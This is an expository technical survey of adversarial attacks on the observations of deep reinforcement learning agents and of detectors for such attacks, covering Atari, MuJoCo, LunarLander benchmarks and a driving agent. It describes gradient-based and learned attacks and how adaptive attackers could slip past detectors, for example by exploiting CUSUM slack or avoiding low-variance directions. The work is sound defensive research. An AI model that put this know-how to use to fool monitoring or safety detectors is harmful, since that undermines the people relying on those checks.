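# Detecting adversarial observations in deep reinforcement learning

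## How an agent's observations are attacked and what a detector must decide

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, shifting its behaviour towards actions that earn more reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions, so that the agent can work from raw inputs such as screen images. An attacker can make a neural network mislabel an image by changing it slightly in a carefully chosen direction, even when a person can't tell the two images apart. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that the same kind of attack makes a trained game-playing agent play badly.

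Some researchers respond by training agents to be less affected by such changes. Others add a detector, a program that runs alongside the agent and tries to recognise a manipulated input before the agent acts on it.

### The agent and its game

Much of the work uses games for the Atari 2600, an old home console that displayed 60 frames a second. Agents normally repeat each action for several frames, most commonly four according to *Go-Explore* (2019), which leaves one decision every fifteenth of a second by the arithmetic in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016). In the set-up of Huang and colleagues, the network receives the last four images, each reduced to 84 × 84 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. It takes in 28,224 numbers and outputs one probability for each joystick action. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle and tries to get a ball past its opponent, and the final score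 ranges from −21 to +21.

The theory describes such a game as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less than early ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action; those probabilities together are the *action distribution*. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, and the *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ when $\pi$ picks the actions. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

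$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\pi(s')\big]$$

The value of a position is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next position, averaged over what the agent and the game might do. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows its policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns $Q$ and takes the action with the highest value, while algorithms such as A3C and PPO learn the policy itself.

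In Pong, the *true state* is the actual condition of the game inside the console, including the ball's position and speed. The agent receives only an *observation*, a stack of pictures, which can omit part of the true state even without an attacker. In Space Invaders, for example, the console draws enemy shots only on every second frame, so an agent that gets the wrong frames never sees them. Such gaps are usually modeled with a partially observable Markov decision process, which assigns a fixed probability to each observation given the true state. Most work in the area adopts it as the more general framework, according to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

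Many attack papers use $s$ for whatever enters the network and call it the state, so "state perturbation" nearly always means a change to the input that leaves the game itself unchanged. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) uses separate symbols for the state and the observation. An *adversarial state sample*, despite its name, is an observation that someone deliberately altered or chose to make the agent act badly.

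### A false picture of a true game

The standard formal model comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their *state-adversarial Markov decision process* adds an adversary $\nu$ and, for each true state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of observations that the adversary may present. At each step the adversary picks $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$, the agent draws its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, and the game then moves on from $s$ and pays its reward as though nobody had touched the picture. The value under attack is

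$$\tilde V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\nu(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

Apart from the tildes, the only difference from the ordinary Bellman equation is the $\nu(s)$ inside the policy. The adversary can therefore do damage only by making the agent choose worse actions.

$B(s)$ usually contains every observation within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean one, where $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. The most common distance measure is the $L_\infty$ norm, under which each number in the input can change by at most $\varepsilon$. Some limit is necessary because the problem would be trivial if an attacker could replace the screen with anything.

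Attacks on observations differ from settings where the world itself changes. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities shift, as when a robot is heavier than it was in training. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), the attacker controls an opponent in a simulated sport and can influence the victim's observations only by moving the opponent's body, so those observations are odd but accurate.

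Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy the value under the worst possible adversary is well defined, and that repeated use of a Bellman equation with a minimum over $B(s)$ converges to it. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns nothing under attack while a random policy still earns something, and sometimes no policy is best in every state at once. They also bounded the harm:

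$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\le \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

Here $\tilde V$ is the value under the worst adversary, and $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the summed absolute difference between two action distributions. The bound limits the loss in value in proportion to how far an attack can move the action distribution, but the constant is large. It is $\alpha=2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ that is about 19,800 times the largest reward, whereas no two values can differ by more than 200 times it. The bound is therefore informative only if no permitted change moves the action distribution by more than about one per cent. It is more useful as a reason to keep the action distribution steady than as a guarantee.

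### How attackers compute the change

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes one step:

$$\tilde s = s+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(\theta,s,y)\big)$$

$J$ is a loss that is small when the policy with weights $\theta$ favours its currently preferred action, so the step moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes that action less likely. Huang and colleagues tested this attack on four Atari games with three training algorithms. In many cases $\varepsilon=0.001$ cut the agent's return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so converting the input back to 8 bits removes the change. The attacker must therefore be able to modify the network's input after the last such conversion, which requires much more access than placing something in front of a camera. They also tried an $L_1$ budget, which permits large changes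 to a few pixels. In Pong, the most effective attack under this budget added a fake ball below the real one.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and, after each repetition, moves the result back inside the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents it as the more powerful, multi-step version of FGSM:

$$\tilde s^{\,k+1}=\Pi_{B(s)}\Big(\tilde s^{\,k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(\theta,\tilde s^{\,k},y)\big)\Big)$$

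The *Carlini-Wagner attack*, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that works instead of spending a fixed budget:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(s+\delta)\quad\text{with } s+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The function $f$ is zero or negative exactly when the network gives the output that the attacker wants, and $c$ sets the weight given to success relative to the size of the perturbation. The search is slow because the original evaluation tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 gradient steps each, or up to 200,000 steps for one image, while FGSM needs one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the attack as generally stronger than FGSM but needing more computation. An emulator can be paused during the search, but a machine that decides 15 times a second leaves too little time for it. An attacker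 may then prefer a *universal perturbation*, one fixed change prepared in advance that misleads the policy on many different observations.

These three methods attack one decision at a time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained the attacker itself by reinforcement learning. From the attacker's side, a fixed agent and its game merge into a single Markov decision process: the attacker's "action" is the false observation and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign flipped,

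$$\nu^*=\arg\min_{\nu(s)\in B(s)}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

A learned adversary can give up a small gain now for a larger one later. It learns by playing against the agent many times and doesn't need access to the policy's gradients. It made simulated walking robots walk the wrong way and collect negative returns, whereas earlier strong attacks left them standing still with a small positive return.

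A malicious change to an agent's observations can reduce its return far more than random noise of the same size. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The agent's return was 5,048 on clean observations and 4,463 under random noise with a budget of 0.15. A learned adversary with the same budget reduced it to −213.

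### What the attacker knows and when it strikes

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the policy's architecture and weights. A *black-box* attacker lacks them, and often trains another policy for the same game, computes perturbations on it, and applies them to the target. Huang and colleagues found that these perturbations did less harm when the attacker's policy came from a different random initialization, and less still when it came from a different training algorithm, but even then they significantly lowered returns in most of the games.

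The attacker also chooses the moment. Huang's team altered every observation in the episode. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that this is wasteful and conspicuous: in Pong a false picture changes nothing while the ball is far from the paddle. Their *strategically-timed attack* strikes only when the policy cares strongly about its choice,

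$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a|s)-\min_a\pi(a|s)\ \ge\ \beta,$$

and then uses the Carlini-Wagner method to push the agent towards its least preferred action. On five Atari games this did as much damage as attacking every step, with about a quarter as many altered observations. A second tactic, the *enchanting attack*, predicts future frames, plans a route to a state of the attacker's choosing, and forges one observation after another to lead the agent along it. It got the agent there more than 70% of the time.

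The timing of an attack matters for detection because the steps the attacker leaves unaltered look exactly like normal play. Lin et al. attacked fewer steps partly to avoid detection.

### Scores, thresholds and the base rate

A detector computes a *detection score* $D$ from the current observation, and perhaps from earlier observations and actions too. It raises an alarm when $D\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the *threshold*. The *true-positive rate* is the share of attacked observations that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of clean observations that it flags. An altered frame that does not change the agent's action still counts as attacked, so missing it lowers the true-positive rate even though the alteration was harmless. The task overlaps with out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that are improbable under the training data whatever the cause, but an attacker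 can influence how improbable its inputs look.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The *ROC curve* plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. A detector that guesses at random traces the diagonal, and a perfect one passes through the top left corner. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked observation scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. It weights all false-positive rates equally, including ones at which nobody would run the detector.

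The false-positive rate has to be very low. The Atari agent makes 900 decisions a minute, so a rate of 1% would produce 9 false alarms a minute, or 540 an hour, even when no one is attacking it.

Now suppose an attacker alters 1 observation in 1,000 and the detector catches 99% of those. Out of 100,000 observations, 100 are attacked and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is 999. So 99 of 1,098 alarms are real, about 9%. In general, with $\rho$ for the share of observations under attack,

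$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\rho\cdot\text{TPR}}{\rho\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\rho)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real, and to 0.002% for the detector to raise only one false alarm an hour.

The calculation depends heavily on $\rho$. During a strategically-timed attack, when a quarter of the observations are false, the same detector's alarms are right about 97% of the time. When the average includes months without attacks, almost none are right. Attacks tend to come in bursts, so a detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would cut a 1% false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000. The actual reduction is smaller because consecutive observations share three of their four images, and whatever confused the detector once is probably still on the screen. Waiting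 for a second alarm also lets the attacker act once before the detector responds, which in Pong may be enough to make the agent lose the point.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All these rates describe how a detector performs against a particular attack. An *unaware attack* targets only the policy, while an *adaptive attack* uses knowledge of the detector to mislead the policy without raising the alarm. Formally, the adaptive attacker minimises the agent's return subject to $\nu(s_t)\in B(s_t)$ and the added constraint $D<\tau$ at every step.

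Early work on detection assumed that the attacker was unaware of the detector, sometimes explicitly. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes a detector that uses a second network to predict the next frame. Attacked frames also enter this network, but the paper argues that they do little harm there because the attacker crafted them to fool the policy, not the predictor. This argument is reasonable only if the attacker doesn't know about the predictor.

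Attackers can do more damage when they can see what a defence is tracking. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, studied an agent that moves on a 5 × 5 grid, keeps a list of the possible true states consistent with its history, and chooses the action with the best worst case over that list. This defence changes the agent's choices instead of raising alarms. Over 500 training runs, the agent's average return was −159 against learned attackers that couldn't see the list and −435 against attackers that could.

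### Why not simply train a robust policy?

A detector would be unnecessary if training could make the policy immune to attack. The main robust training methods either train the policy against an adversary or penalise it whenever a permitted change to the observation shifts its action distribution. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training (PPO) with worst-case training, in which the agent learns against the strongest adversary available, and with their own method, BAR-PPO. The table gives returns on clean observations and under the most damaging of six attacks.

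| Simulated robot | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: worst attack | Worst-case: clean | Worst-case: worst attack | BAR-PPO: clean | BAR-PPO: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

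Worst-case training reduces ordinary performance by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this to optimisation. If the attack budget allows only changes that leave the best action the same, a policy that is both optimal and robust exists, but training against the strongest adversary makes the optimisation landscape so rugged that learning gets stuck in safe, mediocre behaviour. BAR-PPO trains against a milder adversary, one that maximises the KL divergence (a measure of how different two probability distributions are) between the action distributions with and without the change. This recovers nearly all of the clean return, and on two of the robots it beats ordinary training. The old complaint that robustness ruins performance is therefore much weaker now, but the last column shows that BAR-PPO still loses between about a third and two thirds of its return under the worst attack.

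Training can also require a lot of data. When the agent and adversary take turns learning, the agent needs about twice as many interactions with the environment. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid these extra interactions by deriving the adversary from the agent's own value estimates.

Robustness to perturbations within one budget doesn't carry over to changes outside it. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested adversarially trained Atari policies on simple image changes such as brightness, rotation and compression artefacts. Over a wide range of settings, these policies were less robust than policies with no robust training. One range of brightness shifts made the adversarially trained policy's performance collapse nearly completely but had a negligible effect on the ordinary policy.

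Caution at run time can also hurt performance when there is no attack. On the 5 × 5 grid used by Venkatesh and colleagues, the agent that always assumes the worst averaged −687 with no attacker present, while a standard agent averaged 7.35. In about 70% of logged clean episodes, the cautious agent hesitated until it reached the 1,000-step limit. It did better under some attacks than with none, apparently because the attacked observations left it with fewer candidate states to guard against. A one-cell attack budget is very large on a grid this small, and the loss was slight on a continuous version of the grid and nil on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Still, the result suggests that the agent should play normally until it has a reason to be careful. Venkatesh and colleagues propose using the cautious rule only when the agent is unsure of the true state or its top actions score nearly the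 same. A detector could also decide when to switch the rule on.

### After the alarm

The usefulness of an alarm depends on the response to it. The simplest response is to stop, which works for a robot arm but much less well for a car in moving traffic or a Pong agent as the ball approaches. Another is to hand over to a person or a fallback policy. A person can't take over within a fifteenth of a second, so in fast tasks the fallback has to be automatic. Zhang and colleagues mention one earlier design in which a master agent looks for signs of an adversary and switches between several sub-policies. The third response is to substitute a repaired observation and continue. The visual-foresight detector does roughly this by feeding its predicted frame to the policy and suggesting the resulting action in place of the one the suspect frame would have produced.

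How the agent responds to an alarm determines how many false alarms are tolerable. Nine emergency stops a minute would make any agent useless, whereas replacing nine frames a minute may barely affect performance if the repaired frames are accurate. The response also gives the attacker another target, because if an alarm halts the agent, an attacker who can trigger alarms at will can stop it without fooling the policy.

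## Ordinary anomaly detection and how attacks differ from faults

Engineers were monitoring machines for problems such as failed sensors, worn joints and floors more slippery than the simulated ones long before anyone attacked a neural network. An *anomaly detector* learns what normal data look like from clean examples alone and gives a high detection score to data that depart from them. Because it needs no examples of what it is meant to catch, it could also detect adversarial state samples if they too depart from normal data.

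In some published tests this works almost perfectly. How much those results mean depends on what the testers injected and how they chose it.

### Four detection scores

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an observation $x$ lies from the average clean one, in units that allow for normal variation:

$$D(x)=(x-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the clean data, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. If the coordinates varied independently, $D$ would be roughly the sum of their squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. The covariance matrix also accounts for correlations between coordinates. For example, if a landing craft normally tilts when it moves sideways, fast sideways movement while upright gets a high score, even if neither the speed nor the tilt is unusual by itself. The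 method treats the clean data as a single elliptical cloud and works less well when they have another shape.

*Reconstruction error* comes from an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into fewer numbers ($f$) and then tries to rebuild it ($g$). After training on clean data it should rebuild familiar inputs well and strange ones badly:

$$D(x)=\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2$$

That assumption can fail because a flexible autoencoder sometimes reconstructs kinds of input that were absent from its training data. Researchers have also used this score to detect attacks on simulated robots.

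Both scores judge an observation without regard to what the agent just did. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, check the outcome of each action instead. Their *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* consists of five networks that forecast the next state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and each trains on a different random resample of the clean data. The detector draws 200 forecasts from each network and keeps the error of the best one:

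$$D_t=\min_{b,k}\ \frac1n\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2$$

The index $b$ runs over the networks, $k$ over the draws, and $n$ is the number of coordinates. Because only the smallest error counts, a single good forecast among the thousand is enough for the step to pass as normal, which suits situations with several possible outcomes. In four simulated control tasks, this score reached areas under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.85 to 0.96, while scoring how much the forecasts differ from one another reached only 0.48 to 0.74. Haider and colleagues suspect this is because the networks often make the same confident mistake.

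*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum and first published in 1954, adds up small deviations over time. It can run on any per-step score $e_t$, such as a forecast error:

$$g_t=\max(0,\ g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

$\nu$ is the normal average of the score, and $k$ is a slack subtracted from the sum at every step. Suppose the forecast error normally averages 1.0, a fault raises the average to 1.5, and the slack is 0.3. The sum then grows by about 0.2 a step and passes a threshold of 5 after about 25 steps, even if an error of 1.5 is quite common in a single clean step. CUSUM is therefore good at catching persistent faults but poor at catching brief ones. An attacker can exploit the slack, because the sum keeps falling back towards zero as long as the score's average excess over $\nu$ stays below $k$.

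### Nine faults on a moon lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026; OOD stands for out-of-distribution) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires one of three engines, or none, to land a craft gently. The observation has eight numbers: position, velocity, tilt, spin and a contact flag for each leg. The detectors learned from 30 clean flights by a well-trained DQN agent. The researchers then ran 20 episodes for each of nine kinds of anomaly, injected one at a time and starting a third of the way through the episode.

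Besides the four scores above, the detectors include disagreement between forecasting networks and a measure of how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge. Two other detectors turned out to matter more. Kernel density estimation flags observations from sparse regions of the clean data, and time-series features summarise a rolling window with statistics such as averages and spreads.

The table lists the best detector for each anomaly. The last column gives the share of clean observations that this detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

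| Injected anomaly | Best detector | AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every sensor | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings shuffled across time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sensors dropping to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
| Sudden shift of all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| All movement scaled up | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.927 | 17.0% |
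| Engine stuck on one action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% |
| Movement scaled up gradually | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.869 | 48.7% |
| Delayed observations | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.697 | 84.6% |
| Movement scaled only when the main engine fires | Ensemble dynamics model | 0.636 | 87.6% |

The four easy anomalies disrupt the normal pattern of the readings or shift them to values that are rare in clean data. Delay instead replaces each observation with a real one from up to ten steps earlier. Every observation is therefore normal, and apart from the first jump they arrive in a normal order, but they lag behind the actions.

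Averaged over all nine anomalies, the ensemble dynamics model scores highest, at 0.874. The autoencoder scores 0.705, Mahalanobis distance 0.649 and CUSUM 0.495, which is no better than guessing.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise an alarm late. Mittag and colleagues set the ensemble model's threshold at the highest score it produced on held-out clean flights. With that threshold, the detector with the best average AUC took an average of 272 of the 334 steps remaining in the episode to raise an alarm.

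The comparison also exposed a flaw in how researchers test such detectors. Many detection scores drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so a detector whose score rises over time can look good when steps after the fault are compared with steps before it. The detector that tracks diverging trajectories had an AUC of 0.901 on that comparison, and still had 0.812 on clean flights with an imaginary fault. When the researchers compared each anomalous step with the same step of a clean flight, its AUC fell to 0.539. Haider's team, like most earlier work, compared early steps with late ones, so its figures may partly reflect this drift.

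*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six tasks, including a small version of the Atari game Breakout. It introduced a detector that forecasts each transition forwards and backwards, corrects the result for the normal drift at each step, and averages it over 20 steps. The detector's average AUC was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the ensemble dynamics model. To catch 95% of the anomalous steps, it would flag 12.8% of the clean ones, down from 22.0%.

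The detector did at least as well without the backward forecast, and the researchers recommend that version, so the gains came mostly from the drift correction and the averaging. The reported averages cover only noise, dropout, sudden shifts and stuck actuators, the four faults that the researchers could grade by strength in all six tasks. On delayed observations, the new detector still scored only about 0.68. The study's thresholds also falsely flagged 5% of clean steps, which at Atari speed would be 45 false alarms a minute.

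### Noise that changes only its pattern

Detectors that look one step ahead can miss small errors that persist over time. Dust on a camera lens, for example, produces much the same error in every frame rather than a new random one, and each error may be small.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built tests around this. They trained each policy with random noise on its observations, so that noise itself was normal. At a random moment in the test episode the noise $Y_t$ became correlated over time,

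$$Y_t=\phi\,Y_{t-1}+\epsilon_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise and $\phi$ sets how much of the previous value carries over. In a second variant the carry-over came from two steps back. The researchers kept the noise level constant, so a detector that responds only to its size would find nothing.

The ensemble dynamics model had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.51 on the simplest test, where the observations contained only noise. When the noise was added to observations from simulated control tasks, its AUC averaged 0.59. Nasvytis and colleagues proposed *DEXTER*, which treats each coordinate of the observation as a time series. It extracts hundreds of statistics from every ten-step window, such as peaks, medians and correlations between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It uses random decision trees to split the data repeatedly, and points that are isolated after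 few splits count as anomalous. DEXTER had AUCs of 0.89 and 0.83 on pure noise and beat the other detectors in 17 of 18 settings with noisy observations. It performed poorly on Reacher, a robot arm task, with AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.63 on the two-step variant.

A second version, DEXTER+C, feeds these scores into CUSUM. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers record the sum's peak in each held-out clean episode and choose a value that only 1% of those peaks exceed. This limits the rate of false alarms per episode, which is usually what an operator cares about, whereas a low per-step rate can still produce false alarms in many episodes. On pure noise, DEXTER+C took 20 to 28 steps to raise an alarm, while the ensemble model with the same rule never raised one within the 200-step episode.

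DEXTER is not a general replacement, though. On changes to a robot's physics or actions, it beat the ensemble model in nine of ten mild cases and lost in nine of ten severe ones. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.76 on the mild disturbances and 0.55 to 0.73 on the severe ones, which is odd because severe disturbances should usually be easier to detect. Nasvytis's team attributes DEXTER's losses on severe disturbances to the longer window it needs. Drift within the episode could also contribute, although Mittag and colleagues found no such drift in DEXTER's scores on their own six tasks.

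DEXTER is also slow. In tests it took between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step, and an Atari agent has 67. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two, the average of the window and the similarity of its latest value to the others. It reports equal or better accuracy with about one six-hundredth of the computation, which suggests that most of DEXTER's statistics added very little to its accuracy.

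### Faults that nobody aimed

OOD-RL-Bench does not optimise any of its nine anomalies against the policy. It never computes a gradient of the policy or compares candidate anomalies by the damage they do. It adds random noise, drops random sensors and shuffles readings at random. The shift, the delay and the changes to movement follow fixed formulas with one severity setting. One anomaly depends on the agent's action, but it targets the main engine only because a configuration file names that engine.

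For five of the nine, including the four easiest, the researchers edited the recording after the flight had ended, so the altered data never reached the agent and couldn't mislead it. This is still a sensible way to test whether a detector notices corrupted data, and it lets every detector score exactly the same record.

In the follow-up, the researchers graded faults by strength before running any detector, so that nobody could pick severities to suit the results. They measured strength by how much a fault changed the data or the executed actions, not by how much it reduced the agent's return.

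In an earlier benchmark, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) injected sensor noise, dead and miscalibrated sensors, slow drift, wind, altered gravity and altered bodies. They did take the policy into account, but they tuned these faults so that the agent would not fail soon afterwards, which is the opposite of what an attacker would do. They also corrupted at most a fifth of the sensors. They wanted warnings that come before a fall, because a robot that is already falling is trivial to detect.

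When Haider's team changed masses and actions by about 1%, the agent's return fell by no more than 1% and the ensemble model performed close to chance, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.58. They accept this result on the explicit assumption that a disturbance that doesn't hurt the agent hardly needs an alarm. They also set aside cases in which the return does not reflect the size of the disturbance. This approach is reasonable for faults, because a stronger disturbance does more harm and is also easier to notice.

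Attackers deliberately break the link between the size of a disturbance and its effect. A detector that responds only to size would give random noise and a learned adversary about the same score, even though their effects on HalfCheetah differ greatly.

### Watching a driving agent's activations

In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, a group led from the University of Cagliari, tested anomaly detectors on real attacks. They trained a PPO agent to drive on a simulated highway. The agent receives the positions and velocities of nearby vehicles and can change lanes in either direction, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to force a particular action at every step. One attack makes the car brake to a stop in its lane, another makes it keep accelerating, and the third makes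 it swing back and forth between lanes.

The detector works on the *activations* of the policy network, the 512 numbers that its hidden units produce on the way to a decision. The network computes them anyway, and they are sensible to monitor because an attack that changes the action must change the last hidden layer, however small the change to the input. Pintor and colleagues fitted eleven standard outlier detectors to 500 clean samples, each from a different drive, with no examples of attacks. They then tested the detectors on 1,000 further clean samples and 1,000 attacked ones.

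Using 500 clean samples, eight of the eleven anomaly detectors identified all three attacks almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. An isolation forest reached 0.99, and two statistical methods had 0.94 and 0.90 to 0.91.

These figures are for a perturbation size of 3.0, the largest that Pintor's team tried. The size is the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, and each number in the observation lies between 0 and 1. If the observation described ten vehicles with four numbers each, a perturbation of this size could change each of the forty numbers by nearly half its range. Pintor and colleagues list no AUCs for smaller perturbations.

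They also measured crashes with one of the best detectors, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the clean data. They set its threshold to a false-positive rate of 10% and stopped the simulation at the first alarm, as if the car had pulled into an emergency lane. The detector prevented the crashes that the attacks caused without it.

But a clean drive lasts up to 40 steps. If false alarms were independent from step to step, the chance of finishing without one would be

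$$0.9^{40}\approx 0.015,$$

so about 98.5% of drives with no attacker would end in the emergency lane, on average after about ten steps. Real false alarms cluster, which would leave more drives undisturbed. Still, a device that stopped the car at random in one step out of ten would prevent many crashes too. The plotted results include crash rates under attack with the detector, but no curve for the same detector in ordinary traffic.

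With AUCs this high, a much stricter threshold would probably have worked against these attacks. For 99% of clean drives to finish, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.025% per step, again assuming independence. A thousand clean samples are too few to establish a rate that low. Even if none of them triggered an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would stop about one clean drive in nine.

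The larger gap is that Pintor's team tested no adaptive attack. Their attacker looks for a perturbation that produces the chosen action and ignores the activations. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for one that produces both the chosen action and normal activations. Such activations exist, at least for braking, because the agent also brakes for good reasons and the clean samples presumably include those cases. They would pass even if the road ahead were empty, because the detector checks each step separately. Only an adaptive attack could show whether a perturbation within the budget can produce them.

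### What makes an observation adversarial

An anomaly is an observation that is improbable under past data. With $p_{\text{clean}}$ for the distribution of clean observations and $c$ for some small cut-off, $o$ is anomalous when

$$p_{\text{clean}}(o)<c.$$

This definition of an anomaly refers to neither the policy nor anyone's intention. An attacker, by contrast, searches the observations within the budget and selects an adversarial state sample for its effect on the agent's behaviour. The sample's probability under past data matters to the attacker only when a detector uses it. Some attacks even imitate the statistics of normal play.

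The usual categories of anomaly in this field don't separate attacks from faults. Nasvytis's team distinguishes *sensory* anomalies, which change only what the agent observes, from *semantic* ones, which change how the environment behaves. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes states that the agent rarely met in training from environments whose transitions have changed. Both schemes sort anomalies by where the change happens, not by whether someone chose it for its effect. In the first scheme, for example, a smudged lens and an optimised perturbation are both sensory anomalies.

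That selection changes what a test result means. A detector that catches 95% of a fair sample of stuck engines should catch about 95% of next year's stuck engines as well, because the way engines fail doesn't depend on the detector. A 95% detection rate on a set of attacks applies only to that set, because an attacker who can examine the detector will use attacks like the 5% it missed.

Fog or a sensor stuck at zero produces improbable observations without any attacker being involved. An anomaly detector should flag them, because the policy may be unreliable in conditions it never trained on. If an attack detector flags them, that is a false positive, because an observation that no attacker altered is clean by definition. A team that tests an attack detector only on attacks and normal conditions will therefore underestimate its false-positive rate.

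Large, crude attacks are both anomalous and adversarial. Examples include the highway attacks at size 3.0 and the fake ball that Huang and colleagues produced in Pong. Ordinary anomaly detectors do well on these attacks because an attacker who ignores the detector has no reason to keep the observation plausible. This is useful, since not every attacker will know about the detector. But the high AUCs in such tests are due as much to the attacker ignoring the detector as to the quality of the detector.

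Whether a detector catches a tiny optimised perturbation depends on what it measures. With the ensemble dynamics model, if an attack changes each number by at most $\varepsilon$, then by the triangle inequality the false outcome can raise the typical forecast error per coordinate, which is the square root of the detection score, by at most $\varepsilon$. The forecast may also move a little, because it starts from a false observation. If clean errors are typically 0.02 and the threshold is 0.05, an attack with $\varepsilon=0.001$, which was enough to halve the return of many Atari agents, has almost no chance of raising an alarm.

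Mahalanobis distance can be far more sensitive. A shift of size $\delta$ from the mean, along a direction in which clean data have standard deviation $\sigma$, adds about $(\delta/\sigma)^2$ to the score. With $\delta=0.001$, that is a negligible 0.0001 if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but 100 if $\sigma$ is 0.0001. Small perturbations chosen without regard to the detector can easily shift data along such low-variance directions, and a hidden layer may amplify the shift further. An attacker who knows the covariance matrix can avoid those directions, but then has fewer perturbations to choose from.

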